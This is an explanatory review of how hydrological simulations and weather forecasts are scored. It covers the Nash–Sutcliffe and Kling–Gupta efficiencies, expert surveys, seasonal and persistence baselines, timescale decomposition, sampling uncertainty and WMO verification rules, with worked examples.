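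The participants often disagreed. In a second phase, 32 people rated a smaller set of comparisons so that many comparisons received several answers. Two people's answers to the same comparison matched only 43% of the time. An individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other raters 51% of the time.

Gauch and colleagues also looked for contradictions, such as model A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A on the same stretch of river. Of 2,507 three-model comparisons, 66% were consistent, compared with 48% expected from random answers. The participants were clearly responding to something real in the graphs, but their answers were quite noisy.

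### Can numbers replace the eye?

Gauch and colleagues then tested whether the participants saw anything that the usual scores don't measure. They trained one program to predict the participants' answers from 14 measures of each simulation, including the NSE, the KGE and their components. They trained a second program, a neural network, to predict the same answers from the flow records themselves. If the experts consistently responded to a feature that the 14 measures left out, the neural network could in principle learn it and predict their answers more accurately.

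The program that used the flow records was right 50% of the time, no better than the 51% for the program that used the measures. The majority of experts had a similar accuracy of 51%, although that figure comes from the smaller second phase. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 34% of the time. Gauch and colleagues conclude that existing measures, taken together, contain what experts consistently look for, and that hydrologists should rely more on them and less on visual judgement.

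The conclusion is plausible, but the test is too weak to establish it. The first program used measures that hydrologists had refined over decades, while the second had to learn any useful patterns from about 11,000 noisy ratings, so it may have missed a feature that experts use. Both programs also missed most ties. When participants called two simulations equally good, the first program identified the tie only 4% of the time and the second 7%.

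The result also does not support relying on a single score. The most informative measure was the KGE for the whole record and for high flows, and the NSE of the logarithms of flow for low flows. But the importance of each measure is hard to interpret because several carry the same information. For example, the NSE and the MSE always give the better score to the same simulation, so the program could use either, and the importance of squared error would be divided between them. The KGE's high importance is therefore not good evidence that experts' judgements agree more closely with the KGE than with the NSE.

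Gauch and colleagues describe an earlier online survey of 150 hydrologists that was less favourable to single scores. It found that no one measure could fully replace expert judgement. The participants compared pairs of simulations on 40 short flow records from French rivers, half chosen for high flows and half for low flows. For each pair, they chose the better simulation or called the two equivalent, then rated the better one on a seven-point scale from very poor to very good.

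The organisers calculated 60 numerical measures for the same simulations and counted how often each measure's result matched an expert's choice. Even the best measures rarely matched the experts' choices more than 60% of the time, and the measure that matched best differed between experts. On one record, 147 of the 150 participants chose the same model, while on another they split almost equally between the two models and a tie.

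For high flows, the NSE rose with the experts' ratings. Simulations they rated good or very good typically had an NSE above 0.8, and those they rated average or slightly good typically had one above 0.65. But the ranges overlapped, so experts could rate a simulation with an NSE of 0.7 as good or as rather poor.

The two surveys conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One compared experts' judgments with single measures and the other with a set of 14, and Gauch and colleagues agree that no single measure reflects everything experts care about. Both surveys also found that experts often disagree with each other, which limits how well any formula could match their judgments.

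### Sound scores or learned habits?

Agreement between experts and a score is good evidence for the score only if the experts judge independently of it. This is doubtful in hydrology, because most hydrologists have spent years looking at flow graphs with an NSE or KGE printed beside them and may have learned to prefer whatever scores well. Hiding the scores during a survey prevents participants from copying them, but it cannot remove any preference they have already learned.

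Habit influences the choice of score, as the history of the NSE suggests. Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024), in *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, found that the NSE is part of the research culture of hydrology and does not appear in neighbouring fields. They warn that acceptance by colleagues can itself become a reason to trust a model, including when its results inform policy.

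The habit has persisted despite much criticism. Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics that matter*, informally reviewed 60 modelling studies and found that most gave little or no reason for the score they had used in calibration. The reasons given were often the familiar ones, that the score was widely used or allowed comparison with earlier work. The 60 studies came from the reviewers' own library, so the exact proportion means little.

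Comparability is still a legitimate reason to use a score in some settings. Clark and colleagues defend the NSE and KGE partly because they support standardised tests, in which many models are run on the same data and scored the same way. A shared score can be useful for such tests even if hydrologists settled on it by accident. Comparability is a weaker reason to use the score when fitting a model that will be used to design a dam.

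These results don't show that the experts in the surveys had learned to judge simulations by the NSE's criteria. If they had all learned the same habits, they would probably have agreed with one another more than 43% of the time. Much of their agreement with the NSE also has a simpler explanation: floods take up most of the height of an ordinary river flow graph and draw the eye, and squared error gives the most weight to the same days. Gauch and colleagues found that the measures that best predicted judgements of the whole record were similar to those for high flows. People who had never heard of the NSE might therefore agree with it because they were focusing on the peaks.

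Pairs like the two synthetic floods could help separate these explanations. The graph clearly shows that only one simulation gets the second flood right, but the KGE ranks the other one higher. If hydrologists who regularly use the KGE chose the worse simulation more often than newcomers did, habit would be the more likely cause. Gauch and colleagues recorded their participants' experience, but they drew the pairs of simulations at random, so few are likely to have had such a clear conflict between the graph and the score.

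## Large samples of rivers: what high scores conceal in real simulations

A river fed by melting snow rises every summer and falls every winter. The observed mean is constant, so almost any model that puts the high flows in summer will beat it easily. On a river that fluctuates about a steady level, a model can beat the mean only by getting the individual rises and falls right. Schaefli and Gupta therefore wanted hydrologists to report the NSE beside the score of a baseline suited to the river (*Do Nash values have value?*, 2007).

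### Harder baselines

For strongly seasonal rivers, Schaefli and Gupta recommended using the average flow for each calendar day as a benchmark. The value for 14 June, for example, is the mean of all flows observed on that date in the record. In an earlier study of high Alpine catchments by Schaefli and others, some simulations with randomly chosen values for a model's seven parameters had an NSE above 0.9, but the calendar-day averages already scored 0.85.

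The skill-score formula works with any baseline. If NSEb is the baseline's own NSE, the model's skill relative to it is

skill = (NSE − NSEb) / (1 − NSEb)

which Schaefli and Gupta call the benchmark efficiency. They give these scores for one model on three Alpine rivers:

| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day average | Skill over the calendar-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
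| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The three NSE values are within 0.04 of each other. But on the Lonza the model removes 71% of the squared error that the seasonal average leaves, and on the Drance only 38%. (The last column follows from the formula. Schaefli and Gupta print lower values, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22. The gap is too large to come from rounding, but the order of the rivers is the same.)

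A river that responds mainly to rain needs a different baseline. Schaefli and Gupta scale the daily precipitation so that its total matches the river's, delay it by a day or two, and smooth it with a moving average. The result has no soil, no evaporation and no groundwater, but it rises after rain and falls in dry weather, as any reasonable simulation should. They compared it with three simulations that all had an NSE of 0.87:

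| River and period | NSE of the model | NSE of the smoothed rainfall | Skill over the smoothed rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, 1948 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

On the Rietholzbach, a Swiss stream, the smoothed-rainfall baseline is nearly useless for predicting flow, and the model adds a great deal. On the Leaf River in 1978, the baseline alone achieves most of the model's performance. Schaefli and Gupta conclude that the Leaf River model was considerably worse in 1978 than in 1948, its calibration year. That may be a little harsh, because the baseline's delay and smoothing differ between the two years, so it was refitted to 1978 and the model was not.

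A seasonal baseline also changes how well a model appears to perform across a whole country. In *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA*, Newman, Clark and colleagues (2015) calibrated a standard American rainfall-runoff model to daily flows in 671 basins. They scored it against the observed mean, and then against the average flow in the 31 days around each calendar day.

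| Share of basins | Against the observed mean | Against the seasonal average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55, calibration | 90% | 85% |
| Above 0.55, evaluation | 72% | 57% |
| Above 0.8, calibration | 34% | 17% |
| Above 0.8, evaluation | 12% | 4% |

The number of basins scoring above 0.8 fell by half in calibration and by almost two-thirds in evaluation. Scores fell in most basins dominated by snowmelt. Basins in the southeast and northwest scored highest, because frequent rain there produces a lot of variation that can't be predicted from the time of year.

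### Splitting the flow by timescale

A seasonal baseline shows how much a model adds to the seasonal cycle, but not whether it adds the response to storms or the difference between wet and dry years. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, separate these two. They subtract the seasonal part, which is the average for each calendar day, from the record and use a Fourier transform to express the remainder as a sum of waves of different lengths. Waves longer than six months form the interannual part, and shorter ones form the irregular part. The limit is six months instead of a year so that an unusually wet summer counts as interannual.

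The three parts are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the observed flow. The simulated flow splits in the same way, and therefore so do the errors. The overall MSE is the sum of the MSEs of the parts. Dividing by σo² gives a weighted sum:

NSE = Σ (part's share of the observed variance × part's own NSE)

Take a strongly seasonal river with these values:

| Part | Share of variance | NSE of the part | Contribution |
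|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Interannual | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Irregular | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Whole record | 1.00 | | 0.81 |

The model's year-to-year changes are worse than no changes, which would give the interannual part an NSE of zero, yet its overall score of 0.81 would satisfy most hydrologists. Making the interannual part perfect would raise the overall score only to 0.87, so improving it adds little when a model is tuned for the highest NSE. The calendar-day average gets the seasonal part exactly right and scores zero on the other two parts, which gives it an NSE of 0.80. The model's skill relative to that average is only 0.05.

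This split has no separate term for bias. The calendar-day averages include the overall mean, so any error in total volume is counted entirely in the seasonal part. A model can therefore get a poor seasonal score because it simulates too much water, even if it times the seasons perfectly.

Following the advice to look at correlation, spread and volume separately would not reveal the fault in the example. Suppose the total volume is right and each part of the simulation varies as much as the same part of the observed flow. The three NSE values then require correlations of 0.975, 0.40 and 0.70. Covariances, like variances, add up across the parts, so the overall correlation is the average of these three, weighted by each part's share of the variance, which is 0.905. Both α and β are exactly 1. If the model reversed the interannual part completely, so that wet years came out dry and dry years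 wet, α and β would stay at 1 and r would still be 0.835.

### Eighteen models on seasonal rivers

Rivers with shares like those in the example are in the minority. Ruzzante and colleagues split the records of 17,245 gauges around the world and found that the irregular part made up more than half of the variance at 70% of them. A stream in Morocco that flows mainly in flash floods was 90% irregular. The Candeias River in Brazil was 86% seasonal. The Sturgeon Weir River in Canada, where a large lake evens out both storms and seasons, was 90% interannual, which is rare.

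They also scored the calendar-day average at 20,338 gauges, predicting each year from the other years in the record. The median NSE was 0.11, so the calendar-day average predicts flow poorly for most rivers. But it scored above 0.5 at 10% of gauges, mainly in the tropics, at high latitudes and in high mountains, and above 0.8 at a few of these.

Leaving out the year being predicted matters for short records. In ten years of flow with no seasonal cycle, the calendar-day averages would still differ by chance and account for about a tenth of the variance. The shares of variance come from whole records of at least ten years, so they slightly overstate how seasonal some rivers are.

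Ruzzante and colleagues then collected published simulations from 18 models. Eleven use equations for physical processes such as snowmelt and drainage, six are neural networks that carry information forward from day to day, and one is a hybrid. For each model, they compared the catchments where the seasonal part made up more than half of the variance with the other catchments.

Every model had a higher overall NSE in the highly seasonal catchments. These catchments have more seasonal variance, and the models simulate a larger fraction of it correctly. But the interannual part scored lower in these catchments in 16 of the 18 models, and the irregular part usually did too. The two exceptions for the interannual part are not very encouraging. One was GloFAS, a global flood model whose median NSE was negative in both groups. An anonymous referee of the paper had the impression that the models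 that did better on seasonal rivers were generally those with the poorest scores overall.

The NSE of a slow wave is rather abstract, so Ruzzante and colleagues also calculated 41 features of each year's flow, including the mean flow in each month, the highest and lowest flows, the number of high-flow days and the date by which half the year's water had passed. For each feature, they calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and observed yearly values, which tests whether the model puts the years in the right order. Across 13 models, the correlations were worse in highly seasonal catchments in 80% of cases, and significantly worse in 63%. For monthly mean flows from November to April, some models had correlations close to 1 on less seasonal rivers and below 0.5 on highly seasonal ones.

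In the same comparison, all 13 models had better correlation over the whole record in the highly seasonal catchments, as well as better values of α/β, the spread term in the 2012 version of the KGE. Yet the models were worst at reproducing differences between years in these same catchments.

Part of the gap in interannual NSE may come from the score itself. Interannual NSE divides by the interannual variance, which is often small on a highly seasonal river, so an error of a given size lowers the score more there. Rank correlations avoid this division, but errors in the rainfall data can still easily hide small real differences between years. Ruzzante and colleagues accept that interannual changes are probably easier to simulate where flow varies more from year to year. The result shows that simulated year-to-year changes are less trustworthy on highly seasonal rivers, which matters when planning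 for a drier climate, but it does not prove that the models represent those rivers less faithfully.

Some of the simulations also cover years or catchments that were not used in calibration, while others may include calibration data, as the referee also noted. This would be a serious problem in a comparison between models, but it matters less here because the comparison is between two groups of rivers within each model, and calibration data would tend to raise the scores of both groups. Moving the dividing line from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 did not change the result. Dividing the catchments by the share of precipitation that falls as snow gave similar results in snowy regions, but several other measures of seasonality showed no clear pattern.

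Ruzzante and colleagues offer explanations only as hypotheses. When modellers fit one model to many rivers at once, calibration may capture little more than the seasonal cycle on seasonal rivers and make its further improvements on other rivers. This cannot fully explain the problem, because six of the models were calibrated separately for each river. Many models also leave out glacier change, avalanches and vegetation's response to moisture, all of which can alter a river over several years. Weather stations are sparse in mountains, the Arctic and the tropics, so the rainfall and temperature data fed to the model may miss the differences between years. Hydrologists looking at the graphs may not notice the problem either, because their judgements mostly agree with the standard scores.

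Tropical rainforest and monsoon climates produce 39% of the world's runoff but supply less than 2% of the catchments in the collection. The average score across the collection is therefore little guide to how well a model simulates the Amazon or the Congo.

A high NSE on a seasonal river is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of climate change. The calendar-day average is the same every year, so it cannot simulate changes between years. But Ruzzante and colleagues found that it still scored highly in tropical, alpine and polar catchments when they tested it on conditions unlike those used to calculate it, a test hydrologists recommend for models used in climate studies. They suggest reporting the interannual NSE separately, and perhaps calibrating models to it.

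### Why the whole can score higher than its parts

A hydrologist who suspects that one NSE covers too much may divide the record into seasons, years, or high and low flows, and score each separately. This helps, but the separate scores do not average out to the overall one. Suppose a river has two dry-season days and two wet-season days:

| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1, 3 | 9, 11 |
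| Simulated | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Squared errors | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Variance of the observations | 1 | 1 |
| NSE | 0 | 0 |

In each season the simulation equals the observed mean, so its NSE is zero. Over all four days the MSE is still 1, but the observations now have a mean of 6 and a variance of 17, so the NSE is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94. The components for the whole record also look excellent, with r and α both at 0.97 and no bias.

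Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, describe this effect and give a more realistic case, in which a model scores 0.77 on one stretch of a record, 0.75 on a large flood that follows, and 0.80 on the two together. The reason is that the variance of a whole record has two sources. One is the variation within each part, and the other is the difference between the parts' means. If part k has a fraction fk of the days and a variance σk², and B is the variance of the parts' means about the overall mean,

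1 − NSE = Σ fk σk² (1 − NSEk) / (Σ fk σk² + B)

Without B, the overall NSE would be a weighted average of the parts' scores. B can only be zero or positive, so it can only raise the overall score above that average. The whole can therefore never score lower than its worst part, but it can score higher than its best. In the example B is 16, out of a total variance of 17. (The split by timescale has no B, because each of its parts covers every day and the parts add up to the flow.)

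The calendar-day average is an extreme case of the same thing. Its NSE is zero on each calendar day taken separately, and its overall score comes entirely from the differences between the days' means. Similarly, a model that always predicted each river's mean flow could get a very high NSE on a pooled record of large and small rivers.

Klotz and colleagues explored the size of the effect with records from one American stream. They made artificial simulations with an NSE of exactly 0.5 on low-flow days and varied the NSE on high-flow days. The overall NSE exceeded both parts' scores by the most when the two scores were equal and 90% of the days counted as low flow. B was large in that case because the few high flows were far above the rest.

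The effect can also make a model seem to fail in particular years. In one arid basin, Klotz and colleagues found an NSE above 0.7 for the whole evaluation period but below zero in four of its years, including two below −0.5. The flow hardly varied in those four years, so its mean predicted it closely and was difficult for the model to improve on. Much of the apparent failure disappeared when they divided each year's MSE by a fixed variance, taken from the calibration period. In another year, the model scored −0.5 with the fixed variance, but its ordinary NSE was above zero because the flow had varied so much.

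Neither version is more correct. The ordinary NSE for a year compares the model with that year's mean, while the fixed version in effect measures the size of the errors. The fixed version, or just the MSE, is therefore the better choice for finding the year with the largest errors. Klotz and colleagues report that dividing a record affects the KGE much as it affects the NSE, so switching to the KGE does not avoid the problem. Random subsets cause less trouble because their means are usually close together.

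### A few days can decide the score

A model's score depends partly on which years the record happens to cover. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, found that this sampling uncertainty is substantial for both the NSE and the KGE across a large sample of catchments. They attribute it to heavy-tailed squared errors, a few of which are far larger than the rest and can dominate the score.

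Newman and colleagues measured this concentration in their 671 American basins. In the median basin, the days with the largest errors contributed these shares of the total squared error:

| Days with the largest errors | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Each calibration used about 5,500 days, so fewer than one day in 500 accounted for a third of the error. In 15 basins, a single day accounted for at least half of it. The parameters that minimise squared error in such a basin depend heavily on one flood, and perhaps on one faulty rain gauge. The error was most concentrated in dry basins with little snow, where nearly all the flow comes during occasional storms. Snowmelt spreads the flow and the errors over many more days.

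Large errors are only half of the problem, because the same floods also supply much of the variance in the denominator. The five-day example shows both effects when one day is missing:

| Days used | r | α | β | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.949 | 0.632 | 1.167 | 0.675 |
| Without day 1 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 1.071 | 0.80 |
| Without day 5 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 1.300 | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same model. Leaving out day 1 removes the largest error and raises the NSE. Day 5 has an error of only 1 m³/s but the highest flow. Leaving it out halves the observations' sum of squares, from 40 to 20, but reduces the sum of squared errors only from 13 to 12, so the NSE falls to 0.40.

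Correlation hardly moves in this example, but it would be risky to assume that the components are steadier than the score for real rivers. Both r and α depend on squares and products of the flows, so one large flood can dominate them as easily as it dominates the MSE. The KGE also has substantial sampling uncertainty, so at least one of r, α and β must be uncertain too. Splitting the NSE can show which kind of error lowered it in a particular record, but components from a short record need uncertainty ranges as much as the total does.

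Clark and colleagues' program, gumboot, estimates that range. It cuts the record into years that start in October, draws years at random with replacement until it has a record of the original length, and calculates the score. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which years are in the record. Keeping each year whole preserves the seasons and the course of each flood. The method only resamples recorded years, so it cannot account for a flood larger than any the gauge has measured.

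Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* to check the National Water Model, which forecasts river flow across the United States. They compared its daily flows in about 4,900 basins with up to 17 simple baselines, including the calendar-day average and Schaefli and Gupta's smoothed rainfall. For each basin they took the middle 90% of the resampled KGE values for the model and for the best baseline, and checked whether the two ranges overlapped.

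Sampling uncertainty mattered less than one might expect. In the basins where the model used parameters borrowed from elsewhere, its score range did not overlap the baseline's in nearly three-quarters of cases. Comparing ranges is also a cautious test, because the model and the baseline are scored on the same years, and a year with a difficult flood may lower both scores. Resampling the difference between the scores could therefore separate some pairs whose ranges overlap. Sampling uncertainty is a greater obstacle when comparing two good models with similar scores.

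The best baseline had a higher KGE than the model in about 30% of the basins used for calibration, and in almost half of the others. Gründemann and colleagues chose the best baseline for each basin after seeing the evaluation scores, which favours the baselines, and many of the basins without their own calibration have dams whose operating rules the model leaves out. Even so, the basins where a baseline beat the model only partly overlapped with those where the model's KGE was low. If the model's developers had relied on a map of its scores alone, they would have focused mainly on the dry centre and southwest and missed places such as the Appalachians.

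The choice of score affected this result more than the choice of years did in most basins. The model beat the best baseline in 79% of the calibration basins under the NSE, compared with about 70% under the KGE, and in 63% of the others, compared with about half. This surprised Gründemann and colleagues, because the model's developers had calibrated it to the KGE. Their preliminary explanation is that in some basins the baselines have much less bias than the model but correlate much worse with the observed flow, and the NSE gives more weight to errors in correlation.

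## Verification practice: how forecasters report composite scores

Weather forecasters have been splitting skill scores into parts since the 1980s. When Murphy published his split in 1988, he tried it on two samples of real forecasts, one of minimum temperatures and one of the probability of rain, to see how large the terms typically were. The same squared-error formula works for probabilities because the forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the observation is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

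Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities over ten days:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |

It rains on exactly 20% of the days with a 20% forecast and on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, so the probabilities are calibrated and the conditional bias is zero. Both r and α are 0.6, and the score against the observed mean is 0.36. To make the forecasts vary as much as the rain does, the forecaster would have to replace 20% with 0% and 80% with 100%. That would raise α to 1 but lower the score to 0.20, because two of the ten 0% or 100% forecasts would be wrong.

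A good probability forecast should vary less than the outcomes, and so should a best estimate of river flow. This is obvious for probabilities but less so for flow, because a flow forecast looks like a hydrograph, and people expect a hydrograph to have realistic peaks.

### Potential skill and the anomaly correlation

Weather centres often score forecast maps by the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from the long-term climate average. Murphy and Epstein showed that its square measures potential rather than actual skill. They used the climate average as the baseline, which adds a fourth term to Murphy's split to account for the difference between that average and the sample mean.

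The fourth term can raise a forecast's score even when the forecast is no better. If the river in the five-day example had a long-term mean flow of 4 m³/s instead of 6, the baseline's MSE would be 12 instead of 8, and the same simulation would score 0.78 instead of 0.675. The score would be higher because those five days would have been unusually wet, which makes the climate average a poor forecast.

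Murphy and Epstein applied the split to a small sample of forecasts from a medium-range weather model, for one to ten days ahead. Actual skill stayed fairly close to potential skill up to about four days ahead, then fell well below it, mainly because of conditional bias. They described this loss as the penalty for keeping weather systems in the forecast after those systems are no longer predictable. Murphy (1995) returned to what r and r² leave out in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance in forecast verification*.

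Forecasting centres use the anomaly correlation to judge how far ahead their forecasts are useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) takes 60% as the limit of useful skill for the largest weather patterns, a value based on experience. It notes that at 50%, the forecast has the same error as using the climate average as the forecast.

The 50% figure follows from the formula 2r − 1, so it holds only for an unbiased forecast that varies as much as the weather. At 60%, such a forecast removes 20% of the baseline's squared error as issued, and could remove 36% if the forecaster damped it. An ensemble mean, the average of many model runs from slightly different starting points, is already damped because averaging smooths out the unpredictable features on which the runs disagree. If its α equals r, an ensemble mean with a correlation of 50% removes a quarter of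 the squared error, whereas an unbiased single run with the same correlation that varies as much as the weather removes none. The same caution applies to a machine-learned model trained on squared error, such as the original GraphCast.

### WMO's rules for seasonal forecasts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, includes the split in its rules. Its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, with pages dated 2005 to 2007, covers forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. Forecasting centres calculate the same scores in the same way and send them to a Lead Centre, which publishes them on a website.

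For forecasts that give a single value, the score is the mean square skill score (MSSS). It is the NSE with a slightly different baseline. The NSE compares the forecast with the mean of all the observations, which includes the one to be predicted. WMO instead predicts each year from the mean of the other years, a form of cross-validation. Leaving a year out moves the mean away from that year's value, so with n years the baseline's error grows to

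baseline MSE = (n/(n − 1))² σo²

Writing c for (2n − 1)/(n − 1)², the amount by which (n/(n − 1))² exceeds 1, the score becomes

MSSS = (2αr − α² − βn² + c) / (1 + c)

The correction is negligible for ten years of daily river flow, but it matters more for a forecast of average winter temperature, which has only one value a year. With 20 years of data, a forecast whose NSE is zero has an MSSS of 0.10. The correction also lowers the correlation needed for positive skill at α = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.45, which is why WMO gives the threshold as "approximately 0.5".

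Without c, this is the form of the NSE that Gupta and colleagues published in 2009. The WMO had published it by November 2007 and credited it to Murphy (1988). Hydrologists who cite only the 2009 paper for the formula overlook this official use of it in weather forecasting.

WMO associates the three terms with errors of phase, amplitude and overall bias. These labels oversimplify slightly, because α also appears in the "phase" term. WMO's reporting requirement largely avoids the problem because centres must supply r, α and the difference between the two means at each grid point, and readers can interpret these without knowing how the formula combines them.

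The requirements differ by scale. For temperature and precipitation over the tropics and the two regions outside them, WMO requires one overall MSSS. At each point on a grid with a spacing of 2.5 degrees, it requires the MSSS together with its three components. The overall score is

MSSS = 1 − Σ(w × forecast MSE) / Σ(w × baseline MSE)

where the sums run over the grid points and the weight w is the cosine of the latitude, because grid boxes get narrower towards the poles. The baseline at each point is that point's own climate. A model therefore gets no credit for knowing that the Sahara is warmer than Siberia, as it would in a pooled score.

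The overall score still gives most weight to places where the weather varies most. If one point has a baseline MSE of 4 and a score of 0.1, and another point of equal area has a baseline MSE of 0.25 and a score of 0.8, the overall score is 0.14, which barely reflects the good forecast at the second point. WMO warns that a regional number may not represent the skill in any part of the region, which is a good reason to require the grid-point values too.

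### Correcting a forecast with the components

WMO intends the components to be used. A national weather service that takes a global centre's forecast as the starting point for its own can adjust it, or give it less weight, according to the components at the nearest grid points. Suppose that over 20 years a temperature forecast has r = 0.5, α = 1.2 and βn = 0.3:

| Version of the forecast | α | βn | MSSS |
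|---|---|---|---|
| As the model produced it | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| Mean corrected | 1.2 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Mean corrected, spread matched to the observations | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean corrected, spread reduced to α = r | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |

A forecast that looks worse than useless still contains some information. Most centres at the time applied a simple correction to the mean and variance of their forecasts before issuing them. If that correction sets α to 1, as in the third row, much of the available skill remains unused.

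The gain in the last row is uncertain because the correction is based on the same 20 years of data as the score. In a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily be estimated as 0.3 or 0.7, and a correction based on the wrong value will help less in future. WMO therefore asks for significance estimates for the correlation, variance and bias as well as for the total score.

WMO prefers centres to calculate the MSSS and its components from raw forecasts, before any correction. Correction makes the mean and variance match the observations, so two of the three components would no longer measure the model's own errors. But the published score may then not apply to the forecasts that the centre issued. To judge the issued forecasts, users need a score for the corrected version, preferably calculated from years that were not used to fit the correction.

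WMO (2023), a manual updated in 2024, still requires centres to score seasonal forecasts both by region and at each grid point. They must score the ensemble mean as well as the probabilities, using hindcasts, which are forecasts for past years made with the present system. The formulas have moved from the manual to the Lead Centres' websites.

For forecasts of temperature and wind speed at weather stations, WMO asks for the mean error, the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error as separate numbers. ECMWF's report *Forecast verification using information and noise* gives a good reason to keep the mean error separate. In the tropics, where forecast errors grow slowly, an unimportant change in bias can outweigh every other change in the root-mean-square error. A centre that looked only at the root-mean-square error might mistake a bias shift of a fraction of a degree for a change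 in the model's quality.

### Choosing the baseline

A forecast can score well against the climate average simply because the weather or the river changes slowly. Persistence, a forecast that the latest departure from normal will continue, is often a harder baseline to beat. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference in skill scores*, compared these two baselines with a third that combines them in the best proportions.

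Let ρ be the correlation between the latest observation and the one to be forecast. Persistence repeats the latest observation, so it has r = ρ and, over a long record, the right mean and spread. Its NSE is therefore 2ρ − 1, and it beats the climate average only when ρ is above 0.5. The best combination of the two is damped persistence, which multiplies the latest departure from the climate average by ρ. It has α = r, so its NSE is ρ², which is never lower than that of persistence or the climate average.

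Here is how a forecast with an NSE of 0.80 compares with each baseline:

| ρ | NSE of persistence | NSE of damped persistence | Skill over persistence | Skill over damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.05 |

On a large, slow river, flows on consecutive days can easily have a correlation of 0.95. A one-day forecast with an NSE of 0.80 would then have twice the squared error of a forecast that repeats the previous day's gauge reading, and a reader could not tell this from the NSE alone.

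Murphy noted that forecasters generally agreed on using the most accurate simple method as the baseline. Others had shown some thirty years earlier that a combination of two simple methods was more accurate than either alone, but he was surprised that this had hardly affected practice. He expected that using the combination as the baseline would lower the skill scores of many operational forecasts, which may explain some of the reluctance to adopt it.

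WMO included damped persistence as an optional second baseline for El Niño forecasts, which predict sea temperatures in the central Pacific. The ocean there changes slowly, so persistence is a strong baseline. WMO advised against damped persistence for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, because year-to-year variability changes so much from one season to the next. It also advised centres never to use ordinary persistence with a squared-error score, because that baseline is too easy to beat.

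That advice suits seasonal forecasts better than daily river flow. Damping raises the NSE of persistence by (1 − ρ)², which is 0.25 when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.0025 when ρ is 0.95. A hydrologist forecasting tomorrow's flow on a slow river could use the latest daily value undamped with almost no loss of NSE.

Changing the baseline also changes the size of the terms. In 1996, Murphy derived splits for skill over persistence and over the combined baseline. Against persistence, each term in 1 − NSE is divided by 2(1 − ρ), the baseline's error as a fraction of the observed variance. At ρ = 0.95 that divisor is 0.1, so a bias that lowers the NSE by 0.01 lowers skill over persistence by 0.10. A volume error that is small relative to the river's whole range can therefore matter to someone deciding whether a forecast is better than the latest gauge reading.

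Persistence is a fair test only when the forecaster has a recent observation to repeat, which is not the case for a model that estimates flow on a river without a gauge. Göber (2004) used a skill score against persistence in the *Journal of Hydrology* and followed Murphy in splitting the squared error, five years before Gupta and colleagues published their split in the same journal.

### Attributes and diagrams

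Murphy thought that no single number could describe the quality of a forecast. *Forecast verification* lists nine attributes that he distinguished. Most have a rough counterpart in the NSE:

| Attribute | What it concerns | Nearest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether the average forecast is right | βn |
| Association | How closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line | r |
| Accuracy | The size of the errors | MSE |
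| Skill | Accuracy compared with a baseline | NSE |
| Reliability | Whether outcomes match each forecast value on average | (r − α)² and βn² |
| Resolution | Whether different forecasts precede different outcomes | r² |
| Sharpness | The tendency to forecast extremes | α |
| Discrimination | Whether different outcomes follow different forecasts | rα |
| Uncertainty | How much the outcomes vary | σo² |

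The match is approximate, because the statistics measure only linear relations and Murphy's attributes are broader. But the table shows why α is hard to judge alone. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong. Raising α increases sharpness, but raising it above r reduces reliability.

Murphy also separated a forecast's quality from its value to someone making a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns scores badly by most measures, yet may be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

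The Taylor diagram, a standard tool in climate modelling, shows several of these properties at once. Each simulation is a point whose distance from the origin is α. The cosine of its angle from the horizontal axis is r. A perfect simulation lies on that axis at a distance of 1. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between a simulation and the perfect point is

1 + α² − 2αr

which is 1 − NSE without the bias term. The simulation in the five-day example lies 0.6 along the horizontal axis and 0.2 above it. Its squared distance from the perfect point is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and adding the bias term of 0.125 gives 0.325, or 1 − 0.675.

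The diagram also shows geometrically why α = r. All simulations with the same correlation lie on one straight line from the origin. A perpendicular from the perfect point meets that line at the point nearest to it, which is a distance r from the origin.

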